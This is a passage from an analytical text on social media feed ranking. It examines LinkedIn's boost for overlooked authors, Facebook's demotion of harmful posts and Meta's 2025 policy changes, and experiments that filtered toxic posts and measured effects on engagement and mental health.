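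A change in probability is usually far below 1, so the same $\alpha$ means something different in each version, and readers can't tell from $\alpha$ alone how much LinkedIn values its authors. With a sensitivity of 0.03, the overlooked author's bonus in the example would shrink from 0.020 to 0.0006, and the popular author would win easily. $\alpha$ would have to fall to about 0.13 to reverse that result, even if feedback had no effect on the popular author. The team therefore tuned $\alpha$ separately for each version, first in simulations and then in live tests.

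According to the model, people who visited LinkedIn about once a month were much more sensitive to feedback than daily or weekly visitors, and members who had contributed nothing for four weeks were more sensitive than regular contributors. This makes sense if a first response means more than a tenth one, but the platform also has the least data about these people.

### What LinkedIn's tests found

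LinkedIn measured the effect on authors with ego-cluster tests, which change the feeds of a person's contacts and record what that person does. The first test compared the 2018 formula with a ranker that had no author term. The second compared the new model with the 2018 formula.

| Outcome | 2018 formula against no term | Model against 2018 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Retained authors, weekly | +5.26% (p = 0.02) | +3.5% (p = 0.19) |
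| Public contributors who got a response, daily | – | +4.9% (p = 0.03) |
| Likes, comments and reshares on mobile | +4.99% (p = 0.01) | not significant |
| Likes, comments and reshares on desktop | not significant | +9.72% (p = 0.03) |
| People who commented, weekly | not significant | +2.98% (p = 0.04) |
| Total reshares | not significant | +12.04% (p = 0.04) |

The most important result is the 5.26 percent rise in retained authors, people who posted in one period and again in a later one. The p-value corresponds to a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 percent, so the formula probably helped, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

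The evidence for the more elaborate model is weaker. More people got a response, so the new ranker did send feedback to people who would otherwise have gone without it. But LinkedIn built the model to make authors post again, and the interval for that outcome runs from about −2 to 9 percent. The model may well keep authors better than the simple formula does, but this test could not establish that.

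LinkedIn also looked at many outcomes. Tu and colleagues list seven kinds of metric, some with separate figures for days and weeks or for mobile and desktop. Among 20 unrelated metrics, one on average would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance alone. All four significant results for the model have p-values of 0.03 or 0.04. The 2018 formula raised likes, comments and reshares only on mobile, while the model raised them only on desktop, and there is no obvious reason for the difference. Some of these gains are probably real, but relying on any one of them would be unwise.

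The change had little effect on viewers, by LinkedIn's measures. For the 2018 formula, the team chose an $\alpha$ that left viewers' activity about the same. With the new model, the number of people who liked, commented or reshared on a given day rose by at most 0.47 percent (p = 0.0005). Tu and colleagues point out that the author term contains the chance of feedback, which is already part of the value to the viewer. Adding the term therefore also raises the weight on likes and comments, which may explain why viewers became more active even though the ranker gave their own interests less weight. The increase in likes and comments does not show that viewers liked their feeds better.

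LinkedIn meant to shift about 8 percent of feedback from the top 0.1 percent of authors to the bottom 98 percent, and Packt Hub reports that this worked. The top authors still got more feedback than a year earlier, because total feedback was growing so fast. The ego-cluster tests should capture some of the losses, since an author who loses feedback can be an ego. They probably miss the authors who lost the most, because it is hard to build a small cluster around someone with a million followers.

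### Randomized evidence that feedback keeps people posting

The ego-cluster tests were randomized, so their estimate of the term's effect on retention does not depend on the model being right about individual authors. The model may still pick the wrong authors, because it learned from past behavior. Something else, such as a new job, may have led to both the feedback and the later posts.

On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.756 at predicting who would post, and a later version based on decision trees scored 0.770. These scores offer little reassurance about the model's estimate of what one more like would change, because a model could predict posting even better and still get that effect wrong.

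Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016), in *Estimating Peer Effects in Networks with Peer Encouragement Designs*, avoided the problem with a large experiment on Facebook. They randomly varied how strongly the interface encouraged people's friends to give feedback. People who got more feedback as a result posted more and gave more feedback to others. Estimates from ordinary activity data were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so LinkedIn could not fix its model by shrinking every estimate.

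On Facebook, 10 percent more feedback led to only 0.7 percent more posts on average, according to *Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023). At that rate, getting 5 percent more posts would take about 70 percent more feedback. LinkedIn's result is still plausible, since LinkedIn counted returning authors instead of posts and directed the feedback to people who had been getting very little.

Other experiments suggest that this is the right group to favor. Huang and Narayanan (2020), in *Effects of Attention and Recognition on Engagement, Content Creation and Sharing*, worked with Behance, Adobe's network for artists. They randomly chose which artists would have a project featured during a roughly two-month period, from a queue of work that curators had judged good enough to feature. The featured artists posted more afterward. They also used Adobe's creative software more, so they were making new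 work and not just uploading old files. The effect was smaller for artists whose work had already received a lot of recognition. The effect also faded faster than the extra attention, perhaps because people got used to having a larger audience.

Srinivasan tested much smaller amounts of attention on Reddit by having bots add AI-written comments to people's posts. In an experiment that followed about 90,000 users, three added comments led to 15 percent more posts over the next week, but six had no effect on average. Part of the reason seems to be that other users downvoted the comments in the larger batch more often and accused more of the accounts of being bots. Comments increased posting when they were well received and reduced it when they were not. In a separate analysis of two billion Reddit posts, the first 20 upvotes were associated with a large increase in later posting, and the next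 200 with a much smaller one. That analysis was not randomized, but it supports the idea that additional feedback has less effect as feedback accumulates.

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of encouragement in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. They selected 2,442 posts and comments by relatively inexperienced Reddit users, gave awards to most of these users, and left the rest as a comparison group. The awards came with a short message from an apparent human or an obvious bot. None of the awards increased activity over the next 12 hours, and people who heard from a bot that they had won a lottery wrote less. The last result may be due to chance, because the researchers did not correct the p-values for the many comparisons they made. The experiment makes it doubtful that just any friendly notification will get people to post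 more. However, an award from a stranger is not the same as a comment from a colleague, and 12 hours is a short time to wait for another post.

The closest match to LinkedIn's problem is an experiment with 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks, Twitter raised the scores of randomly chosen authors' posts, which brought those authors more likes, replies and retweets. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) uses the data to estimate how each author's activity changes with one more engagement. This is nearly the same quantity as LinkedIn's feedback sensitivity, but it is estimated from random variation.

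Most users hardly responded to one more engagement. It led the average user to spend about 8.4 seconds longer on Twitter over the following two weeks, while the increase for the top 1 percent was more than two minutes, about 19 times the median. Posting increased too. The strongest responders used Twitter less regularly than others, which fits LinkedIn's finding about monthly visitors, but they also had older accounts and more followers. An author with many followers can usually expect some feedback, so the 2018 formula would give many of these people almost no bonus. LinkedIn was probably right to replace a single curve with separate estimates, although it would need data like Twitter's to trust them.

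These experiments give good evidence that feedback from other people can keep authors posting. But a platform can't infer from a gain for the boosted authors what would happen if it boosted everyone. As Mummalaneni and colleagues note, raising every author's score equally would leave the ranking unchanged.

### Posting more and being better off

LinkedIn wants to count the benefit to authors but measures how often they come back, so it can count a craving for reactions as a benefit. It can also miss a real benefit. Someone who posts every week regardless of feedback may greatly value a thoughtful comment, but the model would estimate no gain because the comment does not change the author's behavior.

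The model also counts an insulting comment as feedback, so an author who posts again to answer an insult would look encouraged. Tu and colleagues suggest separately studying the effects of likes, comments and reshares, and of feedback from different people. This would help, but to tell friendly comments from hostile ones, a model must also take their content into account.

Srinivasan uses a theoretical model to argue that platforms give weak posts too little exposure. Showing some of them bores viewers, but it encourages authors who may write something good next time. A platform that cares about profit counts this encouragement only if it eventually attracts more viewers. Someone who also cared about authors' own enjoyment would show more weak posts. Srinivasan treats further posting as a sign that authors value attention, and warns that this overstates the benefits if social media is addictive.

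To find out whether feedback makes authors better off, a platform would have to ask them. *The Role of Likes* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants used a social media system for a week and were randomly given either 24 likes or one. They then answered questions about their emotions, self-esteem and sense of connection to others. LinkedIn could ask the egos in its tests similar questions to check whether the authors who post more also feel better. It would need large samples, since its term changes the amount of feedback by much less than 23 likes.

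### LinkedIn's feed in 2026

In 2019 Tu and colleagues wrote that their model was fully deployed on LinkedIn's feed. LinkedIn has since rebuilt the system. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a new ranker that uses up to 1,000 posts from a member's history to predict what the member will do with each candidate post, including whether they will spend a long time on it, like it, comment on it or share it. LinkedIn combines these predictions using weights, then applies "additional business logic" to the ranked list.

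Hertel and colleagues do not mention a term for the author's gain. A weight on predicted comments is no substitute, because it counts a comment the same whoever receives it. The new ranker also relies heavily on how popular a post already is, the kind of signal that helped concentrate feedback before 2018. The published tests cover only viewers, who spent 2.10 percent more time on the feed and gave 3.52 percent more likes, comments and reshares. They do not show whether the additional feedback went to neglected or famous authors.

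The system that picks candidate posts from outside a member's network also has a goal based on viewers' activity. Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models*, say that it aims to increase the number of members who interact with posts each day. A like from a member who would not otherwise have interacted with a post that day counts toward this goal, but it counts the same whether the post had no likes or a thousand.

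None of this proves that LinkedIn has dropped the 2019 author term, and whether it is still in use is not public. The term could be one of the unpublished weights or part of the business logic, and a paper about a prediction model has no reason to list every adjustment. RecurPost's *What LinkedIn has published about how the feed ranks posts* (2026), a marketing company's review of LinkedIn's public statements, found no published weights for any of the predicted actions. LinkedIn is clearly still interested in the idea, since Su and Yan's 2026 paper describes a test of a feed ranker designed to encourage feedback to authors.

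## Facebook's demotion of harmful posts

LinkedIn's author term raises posts that benefit someone other than the viewer. Facebook has handled harm to others partly by demotion, lowering the score of a post that breaks no rule but seems likely to hurt people. Anyone who looks for the post can still find it, but fewer people see it in their feeds.

### From predicted harm to a lower score

Demotion usually starts with a classifier that has learned from posts people have already labeled. It estimates the probability that a new post is clickbait, a hoax or something else Facebook wants less of. If the probability passes a threshold, the ranker multiplies the post's score by a number $m$ between 0 and 1:

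$$S = mV = V - (1-m)V$$

The amount subtracted, $(1-m)V$, acts as a negative spillover term. With $m = 0.5$, a post worth 10 points to the viewer loses 5, and a post worth 40 loses 20.

A Pigouvian charge would instead equal the expected harm to other people, however much the viewer likes the post. If a post has a 30 percent chance of being a hoax, and a hoax does 20 units of harm, the charge is 6 units. Multiplying penalizes popular posts more, which makes some sense because they tend to spread further. It also lets engineers avoid expressing harm in the same units as likes and comments, but this means that nobody has to specify how much harm a hoax does.

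### Harm to viewers, later audiences and targets

Facebook's *People, Publishers, the Community*, a statement from around April 2019, gives three reasons for demoting posts. Users dislike some posts, such as clickbait. Others encourage bad habits in publishers, such as recycling other people's work. The third reason is that Facebook considers some posts bad for its community, even though people may want to see them and they give publishers no bad incentives. The main example was misinformation. This third reason concerns spillovers, since it allows Facebook to demote a post that suits both its author and its viewer.

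Facebook's signals differed in whose harm they could detect:

| Signal | Viewer | Later audiences | People the post targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about spam and clickbait | Yes | If their tastes are similar | No |
| Fact-checkers' ratings | If the post misleads them | If the post misleads them | Only if the attack is false |
| Hateful comments under a post | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often, once the abuse has begun |
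| Survey on what is "bad for the world" | Partly | As far as viewers can guess | As far as viewers care |

A post mocking the baker whose wedding cake collapsed could escape most of these measures. The cake did collapse, so a fact-checker has nothing to correct, and the people who see the mockery enjoy it. Facebook's closest tool was a classifier for "hate bait", posts that stay within the hate speech rules but provoke many hateful comments. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company used it only in groups, not on pages.

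Fact-checks also miss posts that mislead without being false. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand compared vaccine-skeptical posts that fact-checkers had flagged with ones they had not. *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that a flagged post was more potent, but the unflagged ones did much more to discourage vaccination because far more people saw them. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney commentary, says the unflagged posts' total impact was 46 times as large.

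### The "bad for the world" experiments

In 2020 Facebook tried to predict harm more broadly. It had asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and the most widely seen posts were rated worse than average. A team then trained a model on the answers to estimate how likely users were to call a new post bad for the world. The team named this probability "P(Bad for the World)", and the ranker demoted posts with high estimates.

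In early tests, people saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in its summary, which Roose and colleagues reviewed. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but neither visits nor time spent fell, and Facebook approved this version.

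A simple example may explain why the weaker demotion reduced engagement less. Suppose a harmful post scores 10 and the best available replacement scores 7. Halving the harmful post's score lowers it to 5, so the replacement takes its place and the viewer sees a post with 3 points less predicted engagement. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers the score only to 8, so the harmful post stays, and only a post scoring above 8 could replace it. In general, multiplying a post's score $V$ by $m$ can reduce the predicted engagement of the post shown by at most $(1-m)V$ points, so a mild demotion removes only harmful posts whose replacements score almost as high. It leaves in place the posts that people are most eager to react to, which may well include many of the high-reach posts that had alarmed the team.

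The Times report gives no figures for the lost visits or the harm avoided, so it is hard to say whether Facebook chose badly. Losing a visit can hurt a user, for instance if they miss news from a friend, but it can also be a visit they don't mind losing. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. In this case, though, the team wrote in its own summary that the drop in sessions made it try something else.

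People answering the survey may call a post bad for the world when they merely disagree with it, so a model that learns from their pooled answers could demote the opinions of whichever side has fewer users.

### Halving a score that has no upper limit

Even a strong demotion may fail to move a post. Some of Facebook's scores had no upper limit, so half of a very high score could still beat everything else in the feed. Suppose the best harmless post scores 100:

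| Harmful post's score | After halving | After a 90 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 75 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Halving the harmful posts' scores moves only the one that scored 150 below the harmless post. Cutting the scores by 90 percent brings the next one level with the harmless post, and the last one stays above it after either cut.

The bonus for predicted reshares could produce scores like these. In the earlier example of the wood stove article, each reshare led to an average of 0.5 more, and the whole chain of reshares was worth 65 points. If each reshare led to an average of 0.99 more, the chain would be worth about 3,500 points. Maya had a 10 percent chance of starting it, so the article would score about 353. Halving that score would still leave the article with about 177 points, compared with 8 for the post about her cousin's kitchen.

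Maya does not get 40 times as much value from the article as from the kitchen post. The article's score is high because the ranker predicts that it will spread. That spread would also make it dangerous if it is false. Leaving the article on top might be right if the score measured its value to Maya.

A platform can fix this by capping scores before it demotes anything. With a cap of 150, no halved post can score more than 75. However, the cap also gives a very popular harmless post the same score as an extremely popular one if both exceed it. Moving a harmful post down a fixed number of places would also avoid the original problem.

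### Measurements from outside and inside the company

According to *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), Facebook said in 2018 that demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false cut their future views by more than 80 percent on average. Demotion doesn't affect the views a post has already received. If a hoax gets 70 percent of its views before anyone rates it, an 80 percent cut in the remaining views removes only 24 percent of the total.

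If a page, group or website published two false posts within 90 days, Facebook could also reduce the reach of everything it published. *Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions against groups and websites* compared engagement per post with and without this penalty, because the researchers could not see views. The median drop was 16 percent among groups whose administrators had announced the penalty, and 31 percent among 138 groups that the researchers identified from fact-checks. For websites, it was 41 to 47 percent.

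The comparisons are not randomized, and the researchers had to infer when most of the penalties applied, so they think the true reductions were larger. The penalty does not seem to have changed how the groups behaved. Those that announced a penalty kept posting at a similar rate, and about 10 percent of their links still went to sites with low credibility. Total engagement with the repeat-offender groups also did not decline during 2021. An administrator could cancel a strike by deleting the false post, even if most of its audience had seen it.

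A Facebook bug illustrates what happens when demotion fails. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) disclosed an internal report on a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". Engineers first noticed a surge of misinformation in October 2021, and the problem lasted until March 2022. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*, writes that the ranker promoted posts it should have demoted. Views of debunked misinformation rose by up to 30 percent, according to Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months*.

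If the bug had switched off every demotion and done nothing else, a 30 percent rise would mean that demotion normally prevented about 23 percent of those views. The real figure could be quite different, because the bug raised some posts and may have left other demotions working.

Fewer views of false posts may not change what people believe. Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues tested this with Meta on nearly 16,000 consenting users around the 2020 US election. For three months, half of them saw about 70 percent less content from sources that repeatedly posted false claims. None of the ten outcomes measured on each platform changed, including belief in false claims and polarization. UTS points out that this removed only about 3 of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, when emergency election measures had already reduced such material for everyone.

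Exposure was also concentrated, with about 23 percent of Facebook users receiving nearly 80 percent of the content from these sources. In Scientific Inquirer's *Cutting Facebook and Instagram Users’ Exposure to Dubious Sources by 70%* (2026), Brendan Nyhan, a member of the research team, argues that the harm is probably just as concentrated and that heavy consumers are the people to worry about. The experiment found no effect on this group either, though its estimates for them are less precise.

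Like the experiment without reshares, this provides good evidence about the typical viewer's beliefs but little about spillovers, such as the benefit to friends who would have received a hoax from that viewer. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, adds that people who post learn from ranking which posts spread, and this gradually changes what is available to everyone.

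### Demoting all news

From 2021, Facebook also demoted news and politics, whether or not a post was harmful. Low-quality outlets had drawn the most reactions around elections. Talaga and colleagues estimate that outlets of every quality fell to similar levels during these years. The change removed the low-quality outlets' advantage, but it also took away most of the good outlets' audience.

The recovery was less even. Reactions per post roughly doubled around the time Meta ended the policy, but the highest-quality outlets saw no increase. Talaga and colleagues estimate that the increase began on December 9, 2024, a month before Meta announced the change, although their margin of error extends to January 12. The election and its aftermath may therefore explain part of the increase.

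### The case against demotion

In *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) cite interviewees who said that Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, called efforts to make conversations on the platform more civil "paternalistic". One proposal, "Sparing Sharing", would have reduced the spread of posts favored by hyperactive users, who, like Dev in the earlier example, have an outsized influence on the ranker. Kaplan and other executives reportedly asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared constantly to sell cookies. Kaplan did not remember the example but confirmed the worry about publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg approved the change but cut its weight by 80 percent.

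In September 2018, managers told the News Feed team that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". If users wanted hostile posts about groups they disliked, Facebook would not suppress those posts unless they broke a rule. In the general formula, this policy sets the welfare weight of the people under attack close to zero.

A platform that hides a post for viewers' own good faces a strong charge of paternalism. The charge is much weaker when the platform demotes a post to protect someone else, because a viewer may be the best judge of whether the post is worth reading but not of how much it harms other people.

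Mistakes are a problem no matter whom the demotion protects. In a January 2025 transcript published by Tech Policy Press, *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*, Zuckerberg says that automatic filters take down too many innocent people's posts and that using them less will reduce "censorship". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, agreed that such filters make many mistakes. EFF (2025) cited reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content.

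A classifier can demote many harmless posts by mistake because most posts are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are harmful, and that a classifier catches 80 of them but also flags 2 percent of the others. It then demotes 198 harmless posts, more than twice as many as harmful ones. The demotions still do more good than harm if the average harmful post they catch would have done at least 2.5 times as much damage as demoting a harmless one does. That seems plausible for dangerous hoaxes but doubtful for merely annoying posts. Mistaken demotions also do less damage than mistaken removals, which were Zuckerberg's main complaint.

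Critics on the right object to who decides what is harmful. Barro, in *Meta Is Right to Fire the Fact-Checkers*, argues that fact-checkers inevitably bring in their own preferences, that these have mostly leaned left, and that a neutral platform should not suppress "misinformation" at all. Facebook's staff knew that even a rule against clickbait affected conservative material more, because the far right had more accounts and publishers than the far left. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the team behind Sparing Sharing, replied that proposals like his had the opposite effect in some other countries. When Facebook gave more weight to its quality scores for publishers after the 2020 election, both Breitbart and the left-wing page Occupy Democrats became less visible.

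These replies show that a rule can have unequal effects without being biased, but they do not answer Barro's complaint, which is about the labels. To answer it, Facebook would have to show that it wrongly demotes harmless posts from the left and the right at similar rates.

Political worries may also have limited the hate-bait classifier. Two people told Roose and colleagues that Facebook did not apply it to pages because it would mainly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, denied that politics was the reason. He said the classifier could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that anyone could damage a page by flooding it with abuse. The second danger is serious because people could use the demotion to hurt the targets it should protect.

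Demotion is also harder for authors to notice than removal. An author whose post gets few views cannot easily tell whether Facebook demoted it or readers found it dull, and so does not know whether there is a decision to appeal. Telling authors would be fairer, but it would also help them evade the penalty. Facebook did notify groups of repeat-offender penalties, and it told administrators in the notice that they could restore their groups' reach by deleting the false post.

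### Misinformation penalties since January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta lifted its limits on civic content and announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. The newsletter Platformer, quoted by Nieman Lab (2025), reported that the company told its ranking teams to stop penalizing misinformation. Futurism, citing the same report, says that the abandoned systems had cut the spread of viral hoaxes by more than 90 percent, according to internal documents. In *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, Iyer (2025) judged the ranking changes the least clear part of the announcement and probably the most important.

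A year later, Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* described a resurgence of viral hoaxes in the United States. Meta had not announced an end to fact-checking in other countries. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues say that the intervention they tested in 2020 "is no longer possible" in the United States, because it relied on fact-checkers' strikes.

The replacement is Community Notes, which lets users add context to a post. Meta publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found in September 2026 that just 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts fact-checked by the news agency AFP's US bureau since April 2025 had notes, compared with 20.5 percent on X. Meta replied that on a given day it labels twice as many posts as the fact-checking program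 did. Both figures can be right if users write notes about different claims from those fact-checkers choose. But requiring agreement probably keeps notes off some of the most divisive falsehoods. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that 1.4 million contributors had averaged only about 0.036 published notes each.

Notes also tend to arrive after a post has gone viral, according to UTS. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, finds in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that notes could improve freedom of expression if they have enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation, but could be risky in repressive countries and during crises. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, the company still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm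 or to interfere with political processes.

The targets of harmful posts may have lost more than the viewers have. *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook have quadrupled since 2025. Meta became less strict about removing such comments in the same period, so the increase cannot be attributed to ranking alone.

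Meta still uses demotion for other purposes. On December 2, 2026, it said it would reduce the reach of creators who do not disclose realistic AI-generated content, according to *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content* (Bell, 2026). This penalty depends on disclosure rather than harm, so it could apply to a harmless fake sunset posted without a label but not to a cruel fake of the baker that is labeled.

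## Experiments that hide toxic posts

When a platform demotes insults and abuse, as Facebook has done, it assumes that people are better off if fewer of them see such posts. Two experiments by overlapping teams suggest that platforms may need to test the direction of this effect as well as estimate its size. Both experiments hid toxic posts from some people's feeds. People whose feeds were filtered spent less time on Facebook in one experiment and reported more anxiety and depression in the other.

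### Less toxicity and less engagement

For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people in the summer of 2022, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded what they saw and did. For the next six weeks it hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 randomly chosen participants. When it hid a post, the next one moved up to fill the gap. The ads and instructions did not mention toxicity.

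A classifier scored each text from 0 to 1, predicting the share of human raters who would call it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid every text that scored above 0.3, a threshold low enough to catch some harmless swearing along with the hate speech. This removed 6.6 percent of what the platforms would have shown and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73 percent.

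| Effect of hiding toxic posts | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Active time | −9% | no clear change |
| Ads seen | −27% | −6% |
| Comment sections opened | −24% | −13% |
| Toxicity of people's own posts and comments | −30% | −25% |

Time on Facebook fell by only 1.3 minutes a day, because people used it for 14 minutes a day in these browsers. The drop in Twitter ads is only marginally significant. People also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social networking sites, so a platform that hides toxic posts may lose some of its audience to rivals.

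A ranker that uses engagement to measure value would score the filter as harmful to these viewers. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested whether that score would be right in a second experiment, with 4,120 people online. Participants practiced transcribing social media posts. Some got a post expressing hatred of Black people, while others got the same sentence about Mondays. The hateful version made people 9.4 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although this earned them nothing. It also made them ask for 62 cents more, on an average of about $13.60, to transcribe 100 similar posts.

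So people may click more on something they would rather not read. The evidence on pay is weak, since the difference is no longer significant when participants from a pilot study are excluded, and swearing did not change how much pay people wanted. But if engagement measured enjoyment, people should accept less money to read the more engaging posts, and there was no sign that they would.

### Rudeness that spreads between users

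The extension never hid what participants wrote, so the last row of the table reflects a change in their behavior. This change is a spillover because an insult in Maya's feed may make her ruder to her neighbor.

People may have been imitating what they read, or they may have been responding to insults in kind, which they cannot do if they never see them. The effect on other users is much the same either way. In a survey at the end, the two groups gave seven toxic posts about the same ratings, so the filter had no visible effect on what people found acceptable, but only about half of the participants answered.

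Contagion also means that a filter for everyone could do more than a filter for a few hundred people. The toxicity of what participants saw fell by 73 percent and the toxicity of what they wrote by 25 to 30 percent, or a little over a third as much. Suppose that a third is the right ratio for small changes too, and that users write everything in one another's feeds. A demotion that reduces the toxicity people see by 10 percent would then make their own posts 3.3 percent less toxic. Their readers would see less toxicity as a result and write milder posts in turn:

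$$10 + 3.3 + 1.1 + \dots = \frac{10}{1-\frac{1}{3}} = 15$$

The total reduction would be about 15 percent, a rough estimate that is probably too high because publishers and politicians write much of what people read and may not respond to their own feeds in this way. The experiment could not measure these later rounds because its participants were scattered among millions of users whose feeds had not changed.

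### More anxiety and depression

The results so far fit the idea that toxic posts attract attention while making people worse off. The next experiment, in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), measured mental health directly. For six weeks, the extension hid Facebook, X and Reddit posts and comments with a toxicity score above 0.33. One wave ran during the 2024 US election campaign and another between May and September 2025.

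The team randomly chose 60 percent of participants to have toxic posts hidden. For half of these participants, the extension also hid posts that a second classifier flagged for describing people as inferior or less human. Another 20 percent kept their usual feeds. For the remaining 20 percent, the extension hid posts at random, at a similar rate, to show the effect of losing posts regardless of content.

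The filter cut toxic posts and comments from 7.8 percent of what people saw to almost nothing. Among the 664 people in the main analysis, it raised an index of anxiety and depression symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations (p = 0.003). Scores on the standard questionnaires rose by 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and 0.9 out of 24 for depression. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points, or by 9 with the depression questionnaire's unadjusted cutoff.

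Hiding random posts had no such effect. People whose feeds had random posts hidden had slightly fewer symptoms than people with untouched feeds, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Six weeks after the main survey, the symptoms of people with filtered feeds were still 0.13 standard deviations higher, although fewer people answered and the estimate is less precise.

The team put the cost at $158 per person. They converted the symptoms into a loss of 0.0195 on a scale of health-related quality of life, where 1 is full health. Six weeks is 6/52 of a year, and they valued a year of full health at each person's household income, which works out at about $70,000:

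$$0.0195 \times \frac{6}{52} \times \$70{,}000 \approx \$158$$

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from $38 to $243. If a year of full health is valued at $150,000, a figure often used to judge medical treatments, the same loss would cost $338.

It would be wise to repeat the experiment before relying on these numbers. The team planned to enroll about 2,578 people but enrolled 1,394, and only half of those completed the six-week survey. Dropout was even across the groups, so it probably did not create the result, but small experiments with significant results tend to overstate effects. The effect is also surprisingly large. In an experiment the team cites, leaving Facebook altogether before the 2020 election improved people's emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations, which is less than half the estimated harm from hiding one post in twelve.

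People whose feeds initially contained more toxic posts also did not decline more. If losing toxic posts caused the decline, one would expect a larger decline among people who lost more of them, unless the effect depends mainly on whose posts they lose.

### Whose posts people lost

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that hiding a rude post can make the reader feel more alone. The post may come from a friend, or from someone fighting for a cause the reader supports, so hiding it removes a sign of what the people around the reader care about along with the rudeness.

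The main evidence is that loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations (p = 0.003), while anger and fear of missing out barely changed. The other evidence comes from comparing groups of participants:

- The increase in symptoms was larger for people who saw more posts from ordinary accounts, as opposed to pages and public figures.
- It was 0.17 standard deviations for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for X, but only 0.01 for Reddit, where people gather around topics more than personal ties.
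- It was 0.19 for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans, but 0.03 for independents. Most of the toxic political posts with a clear side were on the reader's own side.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that symptoms rose. The team added the loneliness questions only after seeing the first wave's unexpected results, so the six-week estimate comes from about 170 people in the second wave. The first wave answered the questions only at twelve weeks, when the difference was just 0.07. Combining the waves gives 0.21. The survey also left out the question about feeling isolated, one of three on the standard loneliness scale.

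The researchers didn't randomly assign people to have more friends in their feeds or to support a party, so these groups may differ in other ways. They also had to guess who was a friend. They counted an author as a peer if only one participant had seen the author's posts and the posts got few likes, but an obscure business could also fit that description. Politics can explain only part of the effect on Facebook, where about 9 percent of the toxic posts participants received were political.

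Another possible explanation is that people who saw fewer rude posts had fewer bad examples to compare themselves with. They rated themselves less favorably relative to others, although this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. If this were the whole explanation, a platform might reasonably give the loss little weight, just as it might ignore the pleasure of joining in an insult. It would have much more difficulty dismissing loneliness and depression.

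The team suggests putting a warning on toxic posts that people can still open, or moderating posts from peers less strictly than posts from public figures. Leniency toward peers would suit viewers who miss their friends, but it could be bad for targets, because a bully is often a classmate or a neighbor. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, propose using language models to soften hateful posts instead of removing them. This might keep a friend's posts in the feed without the abuse, but the friend would appear to have written something they did not.

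### Germany's law against online hate

The browser experiments could not measure what happens to the people toxic posts attack. The best evidence on that comes from Germany, where more than a million refugees had arrived and a wave of attacks on them had followed. Germany then passed a law, NetzDG, under which large platforms have since January 2018 faced fines of up to 50 million euros if they fail to remove hateful posts promptly. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2017) had found that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted crimes against refugees in towns with heavy social media use, and it used Facebook and internet outages to argue that the link was causal.

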